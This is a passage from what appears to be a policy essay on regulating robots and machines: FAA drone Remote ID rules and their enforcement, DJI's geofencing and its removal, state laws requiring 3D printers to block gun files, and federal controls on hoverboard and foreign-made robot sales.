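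Members of the public can see the number and where the pilot is standing, but only the FAA and the agencies it authorizes can match the number to a name. The owner of a drone-racing shop argued in court that this tracking amounted to a search without a warrant. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2022. (China has since begun to issue identity codes for humanoid robots.)

The FAA originally wanted drones to report over the internet as well, to companies that would collect the data. It dropped this idea in the final rule, partly because a broadcast is cheaper and works without an internet connection. As a result, nobody has a national record of drone flights. A broadcast is lost if no receiver is within range.

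### Duties of makers, pilots and home-builders

Makers and pilots have separate duties. Since September 2022, a company that makes drones for American airspace has had to fit them with Remote ID, give each one a serial number in a standard format, and send the FAA a declaration that the model complies. The company assesses compliance itself, but it must also arrange independent audits and let FAA inspectors into its facilities. If the company breaks these rules, the FAA can withdraw its acceptance of the declaration, and customers may then fly the affected drones only at certain approved sites.

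Pilots have had to comply since September 2023. eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, gives them three options:

- Fly a drone with factory-fitted Remote ID that appears on an accepted declaration, with its serial number on the registration.
- Attach a broadcast module, a small separate transmitter, and keep the drone in sight. A module reports the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position.
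- Fly without any broadcast, but stay within sight and inside an FAA-recognized identification area. Only educational institutions and recognized community organizations, such as model aircraft associations, can apply to set one up.

If the broadcast stops in mid-flight, the pilot has to land as soon as practicable.

The home-built exemption covers any drone "that an individual built solely for education or recreation". The production rules don't apply to these drones, so the builder needs no declaration, audit or special serial number. But to fly the drone outside an identification area, the builder must attach a module. The FAA confirmed this in *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which sets out the final rule and answers public comments.

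The FAA first proposed a narrower exemption, for people who had made at least half of the drone themselves. Commenters said that hobbyists rarely make components such as electronics, and a campus of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University said that its students assembled drones from parts bought online. The FAA then dropped the threshold, so assembly alone is now enough. A company that sells a complete kit still has to meet the production rules, but the customer who assembles it does not. The exemption also depends on the drone's purpose. A farmer who builds a drone to spray crops for a living is not building it solely for recreation, and would seem to have all the duties of a manufacturer.

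| Type of drone | Production rules | Rules for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made, over 0.55 lb (250 g) | Apply to the manufacturer | Broadcast |
| Complete kit, over 0.55 lb | Apply to the company selling the kit | Broadcast |
| Built from separate parts for fun or study | Do not apply | Attach a module or stay in an identification area |
| Built from separate parts for business | Apply to the builder | Broadcast |
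| 0.55 lb or less, flown only for recreation | Do not apply | No Remote ID duty |

The smallest recreational drones are exempt from the production rules because of their weight. The pilot's rules don't cover them either, because those rules apply only to drones that need registration.

The exemption also helped the FAA avoid a dispute about searching people's homes. Several hobbyists had objected that the duty to admit inspectors would let officials into private houses without a warrant. The FAA replied that the duty did not apply to home-builders because they were exempt from the production rules. The authorities can check home-built drones in flight instead of inspecting homes. Federal car law has no similar check on owners who disable safety equipment at home.

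Still, home-built drones are easier to fly illegally. The rules do not require that a module be able to prevent take-off, so a drone can still fly if its module is broken, switched off or missing. Owners can also move one module between several drones. The production rules do not apply to people who modify a finished drone, so if a modification stops the broadcast, only the pilot who then flies the drone outside an identification area breaks the rules.

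The FAA states that it does not regulate the import or sale of drones, though these are obvious places to enforce its rules. An importer can therefore sell a drone without Remote ID, and the customer has to notice that it is missing and buy a module.

### Tracing the pilot

Remote ID helps catch violators only if someone receives the signal and can quickly find out whose drone it is. For *Drones* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 23 law enforcement and drone industry groups. The tribal, state and local agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID and said the FAA had not sent them any material on how to use it. GAO did not choose the groups at random, so the results cannot be generalized to all American police forces.

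Even officers who knew about the system could not look up a drone's owner directly. They had to send the serial number to one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also helped with drug-smuggling cases. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, but most drone flights last less than 35 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this arrangement said it would significantly delay their response.

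The FAA has since fixed part of the problem. By January 2026 it had developed DiSCVR, an interface that lets authorized users retrieve a drone's registration and flight authorization. At a conference in March 2026 it showed state and local police how to look up Remote ID data with an app. GAO now counts its recommendations on both points as implemented. The Department of Homeland Security can use the interface, but the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. Homeland Security was supposed to finish an app for police by the end of August 2025. GAO asked about it in January 2026, and its public tracker still lists that recommendation as open and shows no reply.

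### Penalties

The FAA delayed penalties for Remote ID violations by three months for manufacturers and by six months for pilots, until 16 March 2024, because modules were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for identification areas. Congress raised the maximum fine for drone pilots to $75,000 per violation in 2024. That August, the FAA announced that it had proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people, an average of about $12,600 each, for breaking drone rules between October 2022 and June 2024. Most of that period came before the pilots' grace period ended, so the fines are weak evidence of how strictly the agency enforces Remote ID.

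Fines of this size could persuade ordinary hobbyists if the FAA caught enough of them. Suppose a module costs $100, including the trouble of fitting it, and the fine is $12,600. A pilot who considers only the money will buy the module if the chance of getting caught without one is at least one in 126. But leaving the module off also makes the pilot harder to catch, because the drone sends no serial number for a police officer to look up and the officer has to find the pilot some other way.

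The price of an identification module hardly matters to someone planning to drop drugs into a prison. Its broadcast would show the guards where the drone took off, making the smuggler much more likely to be imprisoned.

Authorities can also punish the dangerous flight instead of the missing signal. In January 2025, a drone struck a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires and damaged its wing. Federal prosecutors said the pilot agreed to plead guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a federal misdemeanour, and to pay about $65,000 in restitution. In a notice for a VIP visit to Indianapolis in July 2024, the FAA warned that federal agencies could seize or destroy drones they considered a threat. Such powers work against both home-built and factory-made drones, but the authorities have to spot the drone in time or trace its pilot afterwards.

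### The drones that sensors miss

The largest studies of American drone traffic rely on Remote ID. From November 2023 to November 2024, ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, placed seven receivers in four cities in Indiana and one in Florida, and recorded about 6,300 flights. According to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), two-thirds of the messages came from within a mile of a receiver. To pick up every drone's signal, a city would therefore need many receivers, or many police officers using their phones to detect the signals.

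A larger study followed, partly to measure how well pilots keep to the rules. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* describes the study's aims and warns of problems with data quality. DroneXL, a drone news site, reports that the study used 166 sensors at 64 locations, with data up to November 2025. DJI made more than 96 percent of the drones detected, the American manufacturer Skydio slightly more than 1 percent, and all other makers together less than 2.4 percent, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*.

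These shares cover only drones that broadcast, so they leave out home-built drones without a module and commercial drones whose owners have disabled the signal. DroneXL makes this point too, and adds that many drones that hobbyists fly through video goggles, often for racing, don't broadcast either.

The effect on DJI's measured share could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DJI made 800 of a city's 1,000 drones, and that 95 percent of them broadcast while only 15 percent of the other 200 do. The sensors would detect 760 DJI drones and 30 others, so DJI's share would appear to be 96 percent instead of 80 percent. DroneXL cites estimates that DJI makes 76 to 90 percent of sales, so a gap of this kind is plausible.

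The study's safety findings also cover only drones that were broadcasting. Nearly half of the position reports came from drones that were hovering, and more than 92 percent of operations took place within half a nautical mile of the pilot. This suggests that most pilots who broadcast fly fairly cautiously. Pilots who disable the signal may fly quite differently.

Registrations give a second, rougher measure. In April 2025, 50 percent of commercial registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and 31 percent of recreational ones (139,166 of 456,169) listed Remote ID equipment. Some of the other owners are not violators, because they fly only in identification areas or have stopped flying. A recreational owner can also cover several drones with one registration, and the figures exclude people who never registered.

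Counting drones that don't broadcast Remote ID would require a detector that doesn't depend on the broadcast. Researchers could set up a radar or camera next to a Remote ID receiver and count the drones it tracks without a matching message. This would be difficult because, according to ASSURE, small, slow, low-flying drones are hard to detect by radar. Some drones without a matching message might also be lawful, either because a building blocked the signal or because they are too light to need Remote ID. But researchers would still learn more about violations from a rough count at a few sites than from another hundred receivers.

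Remote ID can help against people who refuse to broadcast if nearly everyone else broadcasts. Justice Department officials told GAO that it might help them distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones with a criminal purpose. If one drone in 1,000 is hostile and silent, and half of the harmless drones are also silent, a silent drone has about a one in 500 chance of being hostile. If only 1 percent of the harmless drones are silent, the chance is about one in 11, and it makes sense to send a patrol car. At 2025 registration rates, police would mostly have been pursuing harmless owners who had not bought a broadcast module.

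### Agricultural drones on the federal register

Jonathan Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer, found very poor compliance in a study that does not depend on broadcasts. He picked out 7,459 drones from the FAA's register of aircraft with "N-numbers", the kind of registration that crewed planes have. The drones came from four makers of crop-spraying drones: DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos. The sample may include some DJI drones that do other work.

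Rupprecht Law published his method with the spreadsheet. Remote ID serial numbers have a standard format in which the first characters identify the manufacturer, so he compared each number on the register with the codes in manufacturers' declarations to the FAA. In 4,630 cases, the number did not match the drone maker's code. The owners might have attached separate Remote ID modules instead, but only 18 of those registrations had a module manufacturer's code. The other 4,612 drones, about 62 percent, appeared to break the rules.

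The 62 percent is better evidence of faulty registrations than of drones that fail to broadcast, because the analysis checked paperwork rather than radio signals. Rupprecht suspects that many owners register the number on the airframe instead of the Remote ID number because they assume the manufacturer has taken care of everything. Some of those drones may be broadcasting properly even though their registration is wrong. He could not find a declaration for EA Vision, so he counted every EA Vision drone without a module number as non-compliant. He did the work unpaid and asked readers to check it.

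The count of 18 modules is more informative, because it shows that hardly anyone had listed a module when the manufacturer had not provided factory-fitted Remote ID or the owner had not registered it. These owners were not hiding, since they had given the FAA their names and addresses. Rupprecht thinks most of them don't know about the problem. He also complains that makers who pay to comply have to compete with makers who save money by not complying, which is the usual advantage of breaking a common rule.

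Rupprecht's remedy would build on the FAA's existing approval process. Commercial crop-sprayers need a certificate from the agency, which keeps a list of the drone models it has cleared for such work. He suggests keeping a model off the list until its manufacturer has an accepted Remote ID declaration, and having officials check the serial number when they register a drone or certify a spraying business. They would need to know only a few manufacturers' codes to catch most errors. This would cover farms and spraying companies, which need the certificate to work legally, but not hobbyists, who don't need one.

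### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI began building geofencing into its drones more than a decade ago, when few countries had detailed rules for them. The drone compares its satellite position with a map of airports, prisons and other sensitive places. It would not take off inside the strictest zones, and it stopped at the boundary if it approached from outside. After a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company issued an update that blocked flights over central Washington. Pilots who had official permission to fly in a blocked area had to ask DJI to unlock it.

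In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. Drone Industry Review's *US Drone Regulations 2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports that DJI presented the change as returning responsibility to operators. DJI also argued that the FAA does not require geofencing, and that Remote ID now gives the authorities a way to enforce the existing rules. The argument about responsibility has some merit, because American rules make the pilot responsible for the flight, and a private company had been able to delay surveyors and rescue teams that already had the FAA's permission.

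Safety advocates replied that the change puts a greater burden on inexperienced pilots and could complicate enforcement. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, cited substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had contributed to safety. ASSURE's researchers warned of more incursions into controlled airspace and over protected sites.

DJI's appeal to Remote ID was premature. In January 2025 the FAA's interface was still a year away, and a police officer who had a drone's serial number generally had to wait for an FAA agent. Remote ID also can't fully replace a geofence. If a tourist didn't know there was an airport behind the hotel, DJI's software would have stopped the drone from taking off. With Remote ID, the police may find the tourist only after take-off, when a helicopter may already have had to swerve to avoid the drone.

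Geofencing was much less effective against people who wanted to get around it. By 2017 the company CopterSafe was selling modifications that removed DJI's no-fly zones. Home-built drones never had DJI's software. Their builders can use open-source flight software such as ArduPilot, whose geofence the pilot sets up and can switch off.

While it lasted, DJI's voluntary geofencing covered most of the drones in the country without a law or inspectors, and DJI could update drones it had already sold. Like Asimov's U.S. Robots, DJI protected the public only by choice, and it could remove the restriction without anyone's approval. The FAA, by contrast, published its Remote ID proposal in December 2019, considered public comments, and issued the final rule more than a year later. DJI could not drop Remote ID as freely as geofencing, because the FAA could then withdraw its acceptance of DJI's declarations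 and confine the affected drones to identification areas.

DJI's position may also weaken because the United States barred new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. If several manufacturers share the market, a voluntary geofence would need all of them to agree, and any of them could attract customers by leaving it out.

Nobody has yet measured how removing the blocks affected safety. In the 64-site study, 58 percent of operations were above the altitude limits on the FAA's maps of the airspace around airports. DroneXL argues that DJI's geofencing used to prevent this kind of incursion. But in ASSURE's earlier study, which ended before DJI removed the blocks, 161 of 335 flights near Daytona Beach airport (48 percent) and 99 of 376 near Terre Haute (26 percent) also went above the limits. The blocks did not keep pilots below those altitudes. The two studies also covered different places,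 so the higher figure in the later one does not show that removing the blocks made things worse. Some of these flights may have been legal, because pilots can apply to fly above the mapped limits, which are the altitudes up to which the FAA can approve a flight without further analysis.

The government could bring geofencing back by requiring drones to have it. Manufacturers would have to comply, and DJI already knows how. For home-built drones, the rule would be harder to check than Remote ID. A police officer with a phone can find out within seconds whether a nearby drone is broadcasting, but can't tell that a drone lacks a geofence until it enters a no-fly zone.

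## 3D printers: laws that require them to refuse to print guns

A 3D printer is a simple robot that makes objects. Computer-controlled motors move a nozzle that lays down melted plastic in thin layers. The cheapest models cost a few hundred dollars, hobbyists can build their own from motors, rails and a circuit board, and many printers run on open-source software. In May 2026 New York passed the first law requiring these machines to refuse to print guns, and California followed four months later.

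Both laws are equipment mandates, but the feature they require is harder to build than a cut-off switch or an identification signal. A printer with a gun filter has to judge from an object's shape what somebody will use it for, while a drone with geofencing only has to compare its position with a map. A household robot that had to refuse dangerous tasks would need to make a similar judgement.

### What the two laws require

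Lawmakers want to stop "ghost guns", which police cannot trace through a dealer's records because people make them privately and without serial numbers. Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, reports that about a third of American states already ban or regulate them. Those rules apply to the person who makes the gun, but New York and California have now put a duty on printer sellers.

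New York's governor signed the law on 27 May as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate publishes it as two sections. The first, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), requires a filter. Before every job, an algorithm must evaluate the file and determine that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. Illegal parts include major components, devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun, and unfinished frames. The frame, or receiver, holds the firing mechanism, and American law treats it as the gun itself. The definition of a 3D printer also includes computer-controlled machines that cut material away, so a new computer-controlled milling machine would have a filter too.

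The other section, *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), forbids anyone to sell or deliver a printer in the state without this filter. The attorney general can sue to stop such sales, and anyone who suffers damage from a violation can also sue. A penalty of $5,000 per product, more than ten times the price of a cheap printer, applies only to a "gun industry member". New York defines that term in a separate law, so a court would first have to find that a printer company fits the definition. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences can buy a printer without a filter if the attorney general authorizes the sale.

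California's Firearm Printing Prevention Act, or AB 2047, passed its final Assembly vote by 60 to 18 on 31 August (LegiScan, *CA AB2047*, 2026). The Act requires much the same filter and bans the sale of printers without one (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026). It exempts printers that the entertainment industry uses only to make props, and the state's Department of Justice can add other exceptions.

The Act has no penalty of its own, though earlier drafts would have let people sue sellers. Prosecutors would probably have to use California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice.

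| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who sells or delivers a printer in the state | Manufacturers and anyone else who sells a printer in the state |
| What the printer must refuse | Guns, major parts, unfinished frames, machine-gun conversion devices | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
| Main exemption | Gunsmiths with two licences and the attorney general's approval | Printers used only for making props |
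| Penalty in the law | $5,000 per product for "gun industry members", plus lawsuits | None |
| Start of the sales ban, if officials use all the time allowed | About the middle of 2029 | Mid-2030 to mid-2032, if at all |

The start date of New York's ban depends on a working group of experts. The group has a year from its first meeting to recommend minimum standards, officials then have nine months to write the rules, and the ban starts a year later. If the experts find that a filter is not technologically feasible, the ban is delayed until they find that it is.

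### A ban that depends on ASTM

California largely left a private organization, ASTM International, to decide whether gun-blocking technology for printers is feasible. ASTM publishes technical standards written by committees of volunteers, many of whom work for manufacturers. From July 2027 at the latest, the state Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for the technology that shows it is feasible. If ASTM has done so, the department has up to 24 months to publish its own minimum requirements, and the sales ban begins one year after that. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban will probably never start.

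The legislature added this condition late. Under a draft from June, the department would have written the requirements itself by September 2028. Manufacturers would have vouched for each model, and the state would have banned sales of unlisted models from December 2029.

ASTM had not written a standard of this kind when the Act became law, according to *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026). Its committee on 3D printing works on topics such as test methods, materials and data, according to *F42 Fact Sheet 2025* (ASTM International, 2025). The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Additive Manufacturing/3D Printing* lists three voluntary standards and drafts that the agency tracks in this field. Two deal with particles and chemicals that printers give off, and none deals with guns.

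Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never issue one because reliable detection is impossible, and calls the Act "effectively a nothingburger". That may be too confident. A standard doesn't have to describe a perfect filter. It could set out a collection of test files and the highest acceptable rate of mistakes, and companies that sell detection software have an obvious reason to propose one. But printer makers who dislike the mandate only have to let the committee work slowly until July 2029. New York's experts can't break the deadlock either, because California may borrow from another state's standards only after ASTM has acted. (The European Union has its own trouble with standards that are not ready when a law needs them.)

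### Telling a gun part from a pipe

A 3D printer follows a list of nozzle movements and never receives a description of the whole object, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains in *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026). The user starts with a 3D model, a file that describes the object's surface. A program called a slicer then divides the model into layers and turns each layer into movements for the printer to carry out.

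An early draft of California's Act described two places for the filter, the slicer and the printer. A filter in the slicer can examine the whole model, but the printer then has to reject files from every other slicer. A filter in the printer has to work out the shape from the movements, on a processor that the manufacturer probably chose for running motors, which takes much less computation.

In either place, the filter would compare the shape with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. New York has authorized officials to build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized, and to share it with printer makers and software developers. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, likened the method to a phone app that identifies flowers from a photo. Lieb reports that Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-searching software,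 told an interviewer that the technology is mature and ready for this problem.

An engineer searching a company's parts catalogue for a bracket can ignore a few wrong results, but a filter that refuses print jobs must decide which shapes are close enough to a gun part to block. A stricter filter catches more gun parts but also refuses more harmless objects. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) argues that the real issue is what a part is for, and asks how software could distinguish a gun barrel from a tube. Rory Mir of EFF gave Lieb another example, an S-shaped wall hanger that might resemble a part for converting a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. New York's law refers to conversion parts "designed and intended" for that use, but a file that contains only geometry doesn't record intent.

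Many colour copiers already refuse to copy banknotes, but this is a weaker precedent than it may seem. Central banks print a pattern of small rings on the notes that makes them easy for the machines to detect, and people who design illegal guns have no reason to add a similar mark.

The legal definition of a gun is unsettled too. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) reports on an August federal ruling about when a printed part becomes a firearm. The judge barred the ATF, the federal firearms agency, from enforcing parts of its rule against the company Defense Distributed and members of a gun rights group. New York has its own definition, which includes unfinished frames, so a manufacturer selling one filter nationwide would have to choose which definition to program.

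Gun parts are also rare among print jobs, so even if a filter is fairly accurate, most of its refusals could be mistakes. As an invented example, suppose people in one state start 10 million print jobs a year, and 1,000 of these are gun parts. A filter that catches 95 percent of the gun parts and wrongly refuses 1 percent of everything else would refuse 950 gun parts and about 100,000 other jobs.

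| | Gun parts | Ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs started | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Jobs refused | 950 | 99,990 |
| Jobs printed | 50 | 9,899,010 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the 100,940 refusals would be correct. If the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, at 0.1 percent, about one refusal in 12 would be correct. For half to be correct, the filter could wrongly refuse only about one in 10,500 ordinary objects.

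How much these errors matter depends on what happens after a printer refuses a job. Neither law requires printers to report refusals to the police. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a hobbyist who prints 200 objects a year would get about two wrong refusals, which is annoying but bearable. Some users would get more, though, and somebody who prints pipe fittings for a living might get them every week. If a state later required printers to report refusals, the police in this example would receive about 100,000 false leads a year.

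### The case for a filter

The Justice Department reports that the number of privately made guns recovered in crimes rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. The total for those seven years was 92,702, and the guns were linked to nearly 1,700 homicides. Many people assemble such guns from kits instead of printing them, and the department did not specify how many were printed. Some of the rise reflects better detection. In 2021 alone, the ATF trained more than 1,700 law enforcement agencies to identify these guns, according to USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019*.

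The governor's office says that California police recovered 17 percent fewer ghost guns in 2025 than in 2024, and 37 percent fewer than in 2021, as *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports. The decline happened without any filter on printers, but printed guns could still be increasing while the total falls. In 2022 the Justice Department began to require serial numbers and background checks for certain gun kits, which gives anyone who can't pass a check more reason to use a printer. *Leading the Way* (2026), by Everytown, the gun safety group that sponsored California's Act, reports that police are increasingly finding printed guns and illegal parts across the state.

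Supporters also argue that existing laws are hard to enforce. By Everytown's count, eleven states generally prohibit printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them, but a teenager or a convicted felon can print one at home unseen. Police typically find the gun after somebody has carried or fired it, whereas a filter would act before it is printed. In ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, said New York's law could be "a complete game changer."

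Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his association supports the laws but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will find other ways to make guns. He is probably right about skilled and determined people. But the total harm from printed guns depends mostly on how many are made, so a filter that stopped only the least skilled users could still save lives if those users didn't get guns elsewhere. In the condition for compliance, the filter raises the violator's counterpart to c, which is the time and skill it takes to break the rule.

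### Objections on privacy, open software and hobbyists

EFF opposes both laws. Mir (2026), in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, calls New York's law a mandate for "surveillance and censorship". The worry about surveillance is that printers will send every design, including artworks and unreleased products, to a company's servers for checking. Neither law requires this, and a filter could run on the printer or the owner's computer.

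Manufacturers may still prefer to run the filter on servers, because they can update it easily and don't need to put a faster processor in a cheap printer. New York's library of gun files is another reason to use servers, since the state must prevent misuse of the files and a copy in every printer would be hard to protect. But a manufacturer could install a detector trained on the library rather than the files themselves. New York's experts could answer much of EFF's objection by recommending that designs never leave the owner's equipment.

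EFF's complaint about open-source software was strongest against earlier versions of California's Act. Several drafts made it a crime to disable the filter with the intent to make firearms. EFF argued that a ban on disabling the filter would effectively criminalize third-party open-source software, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The intent requirement would have protected most hobbyists, who change the software to print faster or keep an old machine going. The final Act has no such crime, so it puts no duty on owners who modify their own printers. The federal law on disabling safety equipment in cars similarly puts no duty on owners who modify their own cars.

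Technical rules could still shut out open software. New York's experts have to recommend safeguards against circumvention, and a manufacturer's simplest response would be to lock the printer to approved software. A less restrictive design would put the filter on a separate chip and leave everything else open, as comma.ai tries to do with the panda. But recognizing a gun is harder than measuring steering and speed commands, which is all the panda has to do, and the chip would add to the cost of a printer that may sell for $300.

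Wrong refusals could also turn users against the mandate, as happened with seat belt interlocks in 1974. American safety rules led carmakers to fit new cars of that model year with a device that prevented the engine from starting until front-seat occupants had fastened their belts. The passenger seat's sensor reacted to weight, so a bag of groceries or a dog could keep the car from starting. The interlock got more drivers to wear belts, but many owners disconnected it, and others complained to Congress. In October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks. Printer owners have less political influence than drivers because there are far fewer of them, but most would likewise have to put up with a device's mistakes to prevent something they never intended to do.

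### Printers outside the mandate

Both laws apply when somebody sells or delivers a printer, so people can keep the machines they already own. Decker estimates that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. California's Act bans any sale, with no exception for second-hand printers, so the exemption Morales describes for existing machines seems to last only until the owner sells one. Someone who advertised an old printer in 2032 might therefore need a filter that its manufacturer never offered.

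Printers that people build from separate parts for their own use also fall outside both laws, because nobody sells a finished printer. This unwritten exemption is broader than the one for home-built drones, which still need a broadcast module for most flights. Neither statute mentions complete kits, so regulators or courts may have to decide whether a kit counts as a printer.

For these machines, states have to rely on laws against making the gun. New York's budget act also made it a crime to use a 3D printer to make ghost guns or their components, whether the printer was built at home or bought from a shop.

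## Control at the point of sale: hoverboards in 2016 and foreign-made robots in 2026

New York and California will ban sales of 3D printers without filters only if experts or a standards committee agree that a filter can work. The US government has twice acted much faster against other machines. In 2016 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) blocked sales of hoverboards that failed a battery safety standard. In 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, blocked new foreign-made robots from the US market.

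Both agencies enforced their rules by controlling access to the American market. An American inspector has no power over a factory in Shenzhen, but the factory needs an importer, and usually a shop, to reach American buyers. The agencies can fine the importer or stop its goods at the port.

### How a voluntary standard became compulsory

A hoverboard is a small platform with a wheel at each end. Sensors measure how far it tilts and motors turn the wheels to keep it level, so it is a simple robot that carries a passenger. Many little-known factories, mostly in China, built nearly identical boards and sold them under dozens of brand names. According to UL (2016), the boards were among the best-selling products of the 2015 American holiday season until their lithium-ion batteries began to catch fire.

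UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, writes safety standards and tests products against them. It had no standard for hoverboards, so it quickly wrote one, UL 2272, which treats the motors, battery and charger as a single system. Even a sound battery can burn if the charger overcharges it or the circuit fails to cut the current. The tests therefore include overcharging the board, short-circuiting it, dropping it and exposing it to water.

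UL 2272 was a voluntary standard. On 18 February 2016, Howell (2016), the acting head of the CPSC's compliance office, wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers urging them to follow it. Since 1 December 2015, the agency had received reports of 52 hoverboard fires in 24 states, which had destroyed two homes and a car. Howell told them that his staff considered any hoverboard that did not meet the standard to be defective.

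The word "defective" connected a private standard to the agency's legal powers. Federal law lets the CPSC seek a recall when a defect creates a substantial hazard, and Howell warned that the agency might also seek to detain or seize such boards at import. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must immediately report defects that could create such a hazard, and face civil or criminal penalties if they don't. The letter made it hard for retailers with untested boards to claim they didn't know of a problem.

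The CPSC did all this without writing a regulation, which often takes years. The letter stated only the staff's position, and a company could have contested a recall, but it would have had to defend a product known for causing house fires. ABC7 Chicago's *CPSC* (2016) reported the day after the letter that no hoverboard yet met UL's standards, so at first the letter effectively banned the whole product. UL certified the first model in May.

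### Customs, shops and the recall

Some shops had acted before the government did. In December 2015 Amazon asked hoverboard sellers for proof that their batteries and chargers met existing standards, and it removed many boards from sale. UL 2272 made it simpler to decide which boards to sell, because a shop could now ask for one certificate for the whole electrical system and didn't need to know who had built the board or where.

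Customs officers had also been seizing boards on other grounds. In January 2016, officers in Chicago seized more than 16,000 for counterfeit trademarks. The letter gave the authorities a safety reason to stop boards with genuine trademarks.

Neither measure helped people who already owned a hoverboard. In July 2016 the CPSC announced that ten firms were recalling about 501,000 boards (CPSC, 2016). The notice lists manufacturers and importers, including brands and online sellers that American customers could contact. Regulating at the point of sale let the agency deal with ten companies instead of tracing every factory that made the boards.

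### Fires after the letter

The CPSC received about 20 reports of fires a month during the eleven weeks covered by Howell's letter. Kaye (2018), who later headed the same office, counted 283 fires and overheating incidents from December 2015 to 2 February 2018. Subtracting the 52 from those first eleven weeks leaves 231 in just under two years, or about 10 a month.

The number of fires probably fell by more than half, because Kaye's count also includes boards that overheated without burning. But the first period was unusually bad because many people were charging a Christmas present for the first time, so the monthly rate might have fallen even without the letter. Neither Howell nor Kaye gave the number of hoverboards in use, so we can't tell how much safer the average board became.

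According to Kaye, the incidents "overwhelmingly" involved boards that did not meet UL 2272. This supports the standard, but how strongly depends on what share of the boards in use met it. If compliant boards caused 10 of every 100 fires and made up half of all boards in use, a non-compliant board would have been nine times as likely to catch fire. If they made up only a tenth, the two kinds would have been equally likely to catch fire. A share that low is unlikely by 2018, because it must have grown as shops switched to certified models, but Kaye's letter has no breakdown by year.

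The worst fire happened in March 2017, more than a year after Howell's letter. Two children died in a house fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which local fire officials blamed on a charging hoverboard. The board did not comply with the standard. A recall works only if owners hear about it and stop using the product, and this one covered only ten of the many firms in the market. Boards could still arrive in small parcels from sellers whom no American agency could find.

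The CPSC continued to rely on letters. Kaye's letter replaced Howell's in February 2018 and used softer language, stating that the staff "may determine" that a non-compliant board is a substantial hazard. The agency's guidance page for businesses, *Hoverboards*, still directed companies to Kaye's letter in 2026.

UL 2272 also covered only the electrical system and did nothing to prevent falls, as the law blog Product Law Perspective pointed out. Kaye counted 15 burn injuries and seven cases of smoke inhalation in 26 months. A study in the journal *Pediatrics* estimated that American emergency departments treated nearly 27,000 children for hoverboard injuries in 2015 and 2016, most of them caused by falls. The agency's focus on fire is defensible, because a fire could kill a sleeping family and a laboratory could test for the hazard, but buyers could learn little from a UL mark about their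 most likely injury.

The hoverboard standard had one large advantage over a gun filter or driver monitoring because no customer wants a battery that burns. A factory that skipped the standard saved money on cells and circuits but offered its customers nothing extra. Once shops asked for a certificate, the factory lost its American sales and could not replace them by offering a forbidden function.

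### How a radio permit became a gate for robots

The FCC's control over robot sales has a different origin, in rules to prevent radio interference. Both radio transmitters and electronics that emit radio waves by accident can cause interference, so the FCC requires most electronic devices, including robots, phones and laptops, to have an equipment authorization before anyone may import, market or sell them. This permit is based mainly on tests of a device's radio emissions, and until recently it did not depend on where the device came from.

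That changed through the Covered List, which the FCC keeps under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The list contains communications equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security or to the security and safety of Americans. The first entries, in March 2021, named companies such as Huawei. In December 2025 the FCC listed a whole category by place of production for the first time, adding foreign-made drones and their critical components. It did the same for consumer routers in March 2026 and for robots and power inverters on 28 July.

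For robots, the process had four steps, set out in the notice from the FCC (2026):

1. A group of federal agencies convened by the White House determined that foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable risk, and sent its determination to the FCC on 27 July.
2. The FCC added the robots to the Covered List the next day. It takes the view that the 2019 Act leaves it no choice once such a determination arrives.
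3. An existing FCC rule prohibits authorization for any equipment on the list, and every applicant must certify that their device is not on it.
4. Without an authorization, nobody may import, market or sell the robot in the United States.

The listing took effect immediately, without a new law from Congress. Companies that ignore it risk fines, seizure of their goods and, for wilful violations, criminal prosecution, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

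### Which robots the listing covers

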